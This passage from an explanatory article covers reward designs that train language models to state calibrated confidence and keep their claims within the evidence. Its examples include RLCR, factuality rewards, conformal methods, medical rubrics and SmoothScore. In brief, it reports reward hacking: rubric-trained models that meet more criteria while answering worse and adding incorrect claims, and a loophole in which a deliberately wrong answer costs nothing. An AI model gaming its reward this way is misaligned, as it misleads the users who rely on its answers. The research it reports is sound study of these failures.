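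reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is the same penalty applied earlier to the two stock advisers' forecasts. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
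| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Scoring only for correctness would give this answer 0.60 on average whatever confidence the model stated, so expressing doubt would not raise the model's score.

In general, if an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by stating its confidence honestly, and it gets a higher average reward for an answer that is more likely to be right. Going from an answer with a 60% chance of being right to one with a 70% chance would raise the average reward from 0.36 to 0.49.

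The correctness term is necessary because, with the squared penalty alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state zero confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer at 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues prove that their formula avoids this problem and show that some other penalties do not. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest 60% answer would average 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the zero a model gets for a deliberate mistake. The danger may be mostly theoretical, since *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that their experiments gave no concrete evidence of models exploiting such a reward.

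*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives RLCR's formula in a different way. Some users want an answer only if it is almost certainly right, while others will accept one that is probably wrong. Averaging the reward over every such threshold, with equal weight on each, produces the formula. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a cruder scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Under that scheme, guessing earns more on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above 10%.

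Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | Calibration error, unfamiliar sets |
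|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR caused almost no loss of accuracy. Training on correctness alone worsened calibration on the unfamiliar sets. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, co-author Isha Puri describes such models as becoming "more capable and more overconfident at the same time". When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR cut calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects it cut the error from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with correctness training.

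The reward mattered much more than the prompt. Telling the model trained on correctness to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) tested an equivalent reward and also found far fewer overconfident wrong answers, with slightly better accuracy. But the RLCR model's error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and on some of them its confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 100%.

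### A calibrated claim can still be too broad

RLCR trains a model to state the probability that the grader will mark its answer correct. Suppose a model summarizes 100 trials and the grader checks only whether each summary has the main result right. The model gets 95 right, but 60 of those leave out the patients' ages. If it states 95% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, and RLCR does not reward it for adding the ages. If the grader also required the ages, only 35 summaries would pass, and 95% confidence would be 60 points too high.

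With that stricter grader, RLCR would encourage narrower claims. A sweeping summary with a 35% chance of passing would get an average reward of at most 0.12, compared with 0.90 for a properly limited summary with a 95% chance.

A grader that looks only for errors creates a different problem, because it rewards uninformative claims. "The trial compared dulaglutide with placebo" earns almost the full reward because it is almost certain to pass, even though it omits the result. In question answering, the answer key prevents this by requiring a specific answer, but a summary has no such key, so the reward must also measure how much information the summary gives.

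### Checking an answer claim by claim

For long answers, developers can reward precision, the share of an answer's claims that pass a fact check. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured this with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and uses a language model to check whether the evidence supports the claim.

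Rewarding precision alone encourages answers with few facts, because one correct fact scores as well as fifty. If the reward instead counts correct facts, it encourages invention, because a claim with a 10% chance of being true adds 0.1 points on average and carries no penalty when it is false. Rewarding both can still produce irrelevant answers. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

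Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW

W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and preference count. The first two terms add up to 0.90 + 2.30λ for an answer whose nine claims all pass, and to 0.70 + 2.71λ for a padded version with ten more claims, half of them false. The padded version scores higher on these two terms if λ is above about 0.49.

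Researchers tested several weightings on Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

| What the reward includes | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
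| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The most precise model had the lowest win rate because it filled its answers with true but less relevant statements. With all three terms, raising the weight on detail from 0.01 to 0.1 added about 11 supported claims and four unsupported ones per answer. Before this training, the researchers had taught the model to imitate the most precise of ten sample answers, which cut its supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

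*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses as a comparison a stricter reward that penalizes an answer for any factual error. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with twenty passes 36%. Such a reward puts more pressure on the model to say little.

A web search can also find other trials that support an overbroad summary of the dulaglutide trial. The program would have to check each claim against that trial alone to catch the change in scope.

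### Retreating to a safer claim

A model can replace a doubtful claim with a weaker one instead of dropping it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a way to choose how much to weaken the claim. In the paper's example, a model is asked where Abraham Lincoln was born. The full answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, but a less certain model could say "Kentucky" or just "the United States". Each broader answer follows from the more specific one before it, so it is at least as likely to be true.

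The method uses test questions with known answers. For each question, the developer records how much vaguer the model's answer must become before it and all vaguer ones are correct. With 99 test questions and a target of 90%, the developer sorts the 99 amounts and makes every new answer vaguer by the 90th smallest. A new question of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of getting a correct answer. This guarantee holds on average across questions, so errors may still be common on a hard topic.

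Mohri and Hashimoto's program deletes the claims with the lowest estimated confidence from GPT-4's answers. It could raise the correctness of those answers from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on search questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics, while keeping most of the claims. The method counts an empty answer as correct, so its guarantee of correctness does not ensure that answers are useful.

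In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) rewrite claims instead of deleting them. They collect 100 answers to a question from the same model and group those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they add the closest alternatives and have a language model write a claim that covers them all. If a model usually dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019, the new claim might be that Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020. Covering more of the 100 answers makes the claim vaguer and more likely to be true.

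Accuracy rose steadily as the claims became less specific. Jiang and colleagues report that their small model overtook GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions. But they had told the grader not to penalize vague answers, so some of the gain came from the grading instructions.

They also trained a model to rewrite claims to a requested level of confidence. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level. For a less familiar fact, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "in the year 1994" at a moderate level, which is still useful. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which tells the reader nothing useful.

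To correct a claim that is too broad, a model has to add limits instead of removing detail. A program that deletes uncertain details could therefore make a summary broader. If it removed a separate sentence giving the patients' ages, the remaining sentence would seem to apply to everyone. To correct scope, the program would need a set of versions ordered from broad to narrow and would have to compare each one with the source.

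### Rubrics for medical answers

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight. As *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains, a developer can turn a rubric into a reward by scoring an answer on each criterion, multiplying each score by the criterion's weight, and adding the results. This lets developers reward qualities that can't be checked against an answer key, including careful wording.

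OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known medical example. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. *Health-SCORE* (2026) lists seven themes in HealthBench, including asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty. The benchmark grades accuracy, completeness and contextual understanding, among other categories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

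The scoring therefore takes uncertainty into account, but *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench doesn't formally link its criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. A later version, HealthBench Professional, uses conversations with clinicians. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared that version's 985 clinical criteria with medical guidelines and found support for 881. Only nine concerned a question on which the guideline acknowledged a lack of evidence or consensus, so a model that handled such questions badly would lose few points.

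Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, comes closer to scoring overclaiming. The benchmark has 65 clinical questions from 50 recent Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies of a treatment and grade how certain the evidence is. A model searches the medical literature and writes an answer, and another model marks it. The rubric includes these items:

| What the answer does | Points |
|---|---|
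| States the certainty within one level of the review's | +2 |
| Words the result to match, such as "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low | +1 |
| Claims certainty more than one level too high, or presents the effect as proven | −3 |
| Recommends treatment for a specific patient, or gives advice outside the question | −3 |

Four open models answered each question three times. They rarely got the level of certainty wrong, but 19 to 33% of their answers lost the point for wording, which was the point every model lost most often. Of those answers, 78% were worded too strongly. For example, a model might correctly call the evidence low-certainty and then write that a treatment "makes little or no difference". The penalty for overclaiming applied to at most 1% of answers, because it covers only gross exaggeration.

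A second AI judge found almost the same rate of wording errors, but Gumus drafted the rubric alone, and physicians have not finished reviewing it. The rubric also has an item for limits such as dose, subgroup and length of follow-up. That item doesn't count until a physician confirms it, so the results measure how models word certainty but not whether they keep those limits.

Training on a rubric can also backfire. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items and found that about 90% of the rubrics' emphasis was on what an answer contains and about 9% on what it avoids. After training, the share of "contains" items that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and included more incorrect claims, though the paper does not establish that the imbalance caused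 this. A rubric made mostly of "contains" items would reward a model for mentioning the 26 weeks somewhere, even if its conclusion did not take them into account.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical model that met more of its rubric after training but gave less appropriate answers, as judged by separate criteria from physicians. In one emergency, it told the user to call 911 only after 2,165 characters of other text. Because the rubric's points were added up, points for extra advice had made up for missing the most important decision. Grouping the same criteria, so that a response had to meet all of those in a group together, recovered a third of the loss.

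### Scoring scope against a source

Peters and Chin-Yee propose turning their experiment into a benchmark. One version of its score uses the same subtraction as their headline figure, which lets opposite errors cancel out. Claude 2 would score −3 on the 200 abstracts, although it broadened ten of them. Counting broadened summaries separately avoids this.

The benchmark would make a poor reward without further changes, because a model could earn full marks just by switching to the past tense.

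Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measure scope with a method that depends less on grammar. Their program, SmoothScore, picks out the main conclusions of a research report. For each conclusion, one AI agent searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scores the conclusion on a scale from 1 (no exaggeration) to 5.

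The researchers tested seven systems, including several from 2026. At least a fifth of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more, which they consider materially misleading. On one set of questions, the share was about 29% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude's advantage in the 2025 summaries therefore did not carry over to this task, where models search for sources and write long reports.

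Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying on search excerpts for the rest. The researchers then gave the models the full documents, instructions to match claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more across the 61 questions in this comparison.

| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
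| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions worked much better when the model had the documents, which suggests that a reward for scope would also work better if the model could read the source during training. SmoothScore is still too unreliable to be the only reward. When its judge scored a conclusion 3 or higher, a human annotator agreed only 62% of the time, so a model trained on it would lose points for many claims that a person would accept.

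For summaries of a single trial, a shorter rubric could check the limits directly. Imagine a trial in which 240 adults aged 18 to 45 with migraine took either 20 mg a day of an invented drug, zelquin, or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on zelquin had two fewer migraine days a month than those on placebo. Two models summarize it:

- **Summary A:** "The study suggests that 20 mg of zelquin a day reduced migraine days more than placebo did in people with migraine."
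- **Summary B:** "Over 12 weeks, 20 mg of zelquin a day gives adults aged 18 to 45 with migraine two fewer migraine days a month than placebo does."

The judge first finds the sentence that states the main result. A summary without one scores zero. Each line of the rubric is worth one point.

| Line | The main result must | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Apply to the group the source supports, neither wider nor narrower | 0 | 1 |
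| Conditions | Keep the dose and the comparison | 1 | 1 |
| Time | Keep the period | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | 3 |

Peters and Chin-Yee's coding would reverse this ranking. It would count Summary A as restricted because it is in the past tense, and Summary B as generalized because it is in the present tense. The rubric gives no credit for the past tense or for "the study suggests", since neither states a limit. The rubric would need separate lines for certainty and advice.

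The judge should copy the ages, dose, comparison and period from the source before reading the summary. This matters most for an AI judge, because the models tested by Peters and colleagues interpreted research conclusions so broadly. A developer should also compare the AI judge's marks with those of trained people.

The way a developer combines scope points with other points also matters. Suppose a second rubric awards up to nine points for usefulness, and Summary A gets nine while Summary B gets six. Adding the scope points gives A 10 and B 9, so the summary that overclaims scores higher. If the developer instead multiplies usefulness by the share of scope points earned, A gets 3 and B gets 6. Requiring a perfect scope score would also reject A, but a judge that is right 90% of the time on each of the three lines would then wrongly reject 27% of perfect summaries.

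To train on such a rubric, developers need texts containing limits that a model is likely to drop. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives instructions for writing them. In one example, adoption of digital advisory tools rose 12% "among retail clients in the APAC region during Q3 2025", which a careless summary could turn into a 12% rise everywhere.

### If raters prefer the broader answer

If raters dislike the answers of a model trained to keep its claims within the evidence, later tuning on their preferences may undo that training. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that accuracy and rater approval need not conflict. Two versions of their model had almost the same precision, at 67.8% and 68.1%. The first, trained on pairs that differed in precision, won only 37.8% of comparisons with the original model. The second, whose reward included a preference term, won 54.4%.

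These win rates come from GPT-4o's judgments, which may not match people's. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, citing an estimated cost of $4 each. Damani and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, which don't show whether users like seeing a confidence score after every answer.

Singha Roy and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that stating limits can improve an answer. They had two models revise their reports using the evidence SmoothScore had collected, including evidence against the reports' conclusions. GPT-5 graded the reports on an expert-written rubric, and scores rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. Revising without new material added about one point or less. But the revised reports were two to three times as long, and a grader that looks for particular content may reward length more than a person would.

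Developers can reward both accuracy and approval. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the score from a preference reward model to its factual rewards, to keep answers readable and appealing. If that reward model favours broad claims, however, it counteracts any reward for limiting claims to what the evidence supports.

Whether tuning reduces overclaiming depends on the relative size of the two rewards. In the earlier example, a 0.32-point advantage for broad answers raised their share from 20% to 86%. If narrow answers earn a bonus of 0.20 for correct scope, broad answers still lead by 0.12, and their share rises to 45%. A bonus of 0.40 puts narrow answers ahead by 0.08 and cuts the broad share to 10%. A bonus set slightly too low would therefore still leave the model overclaiming more than it did before tuning.
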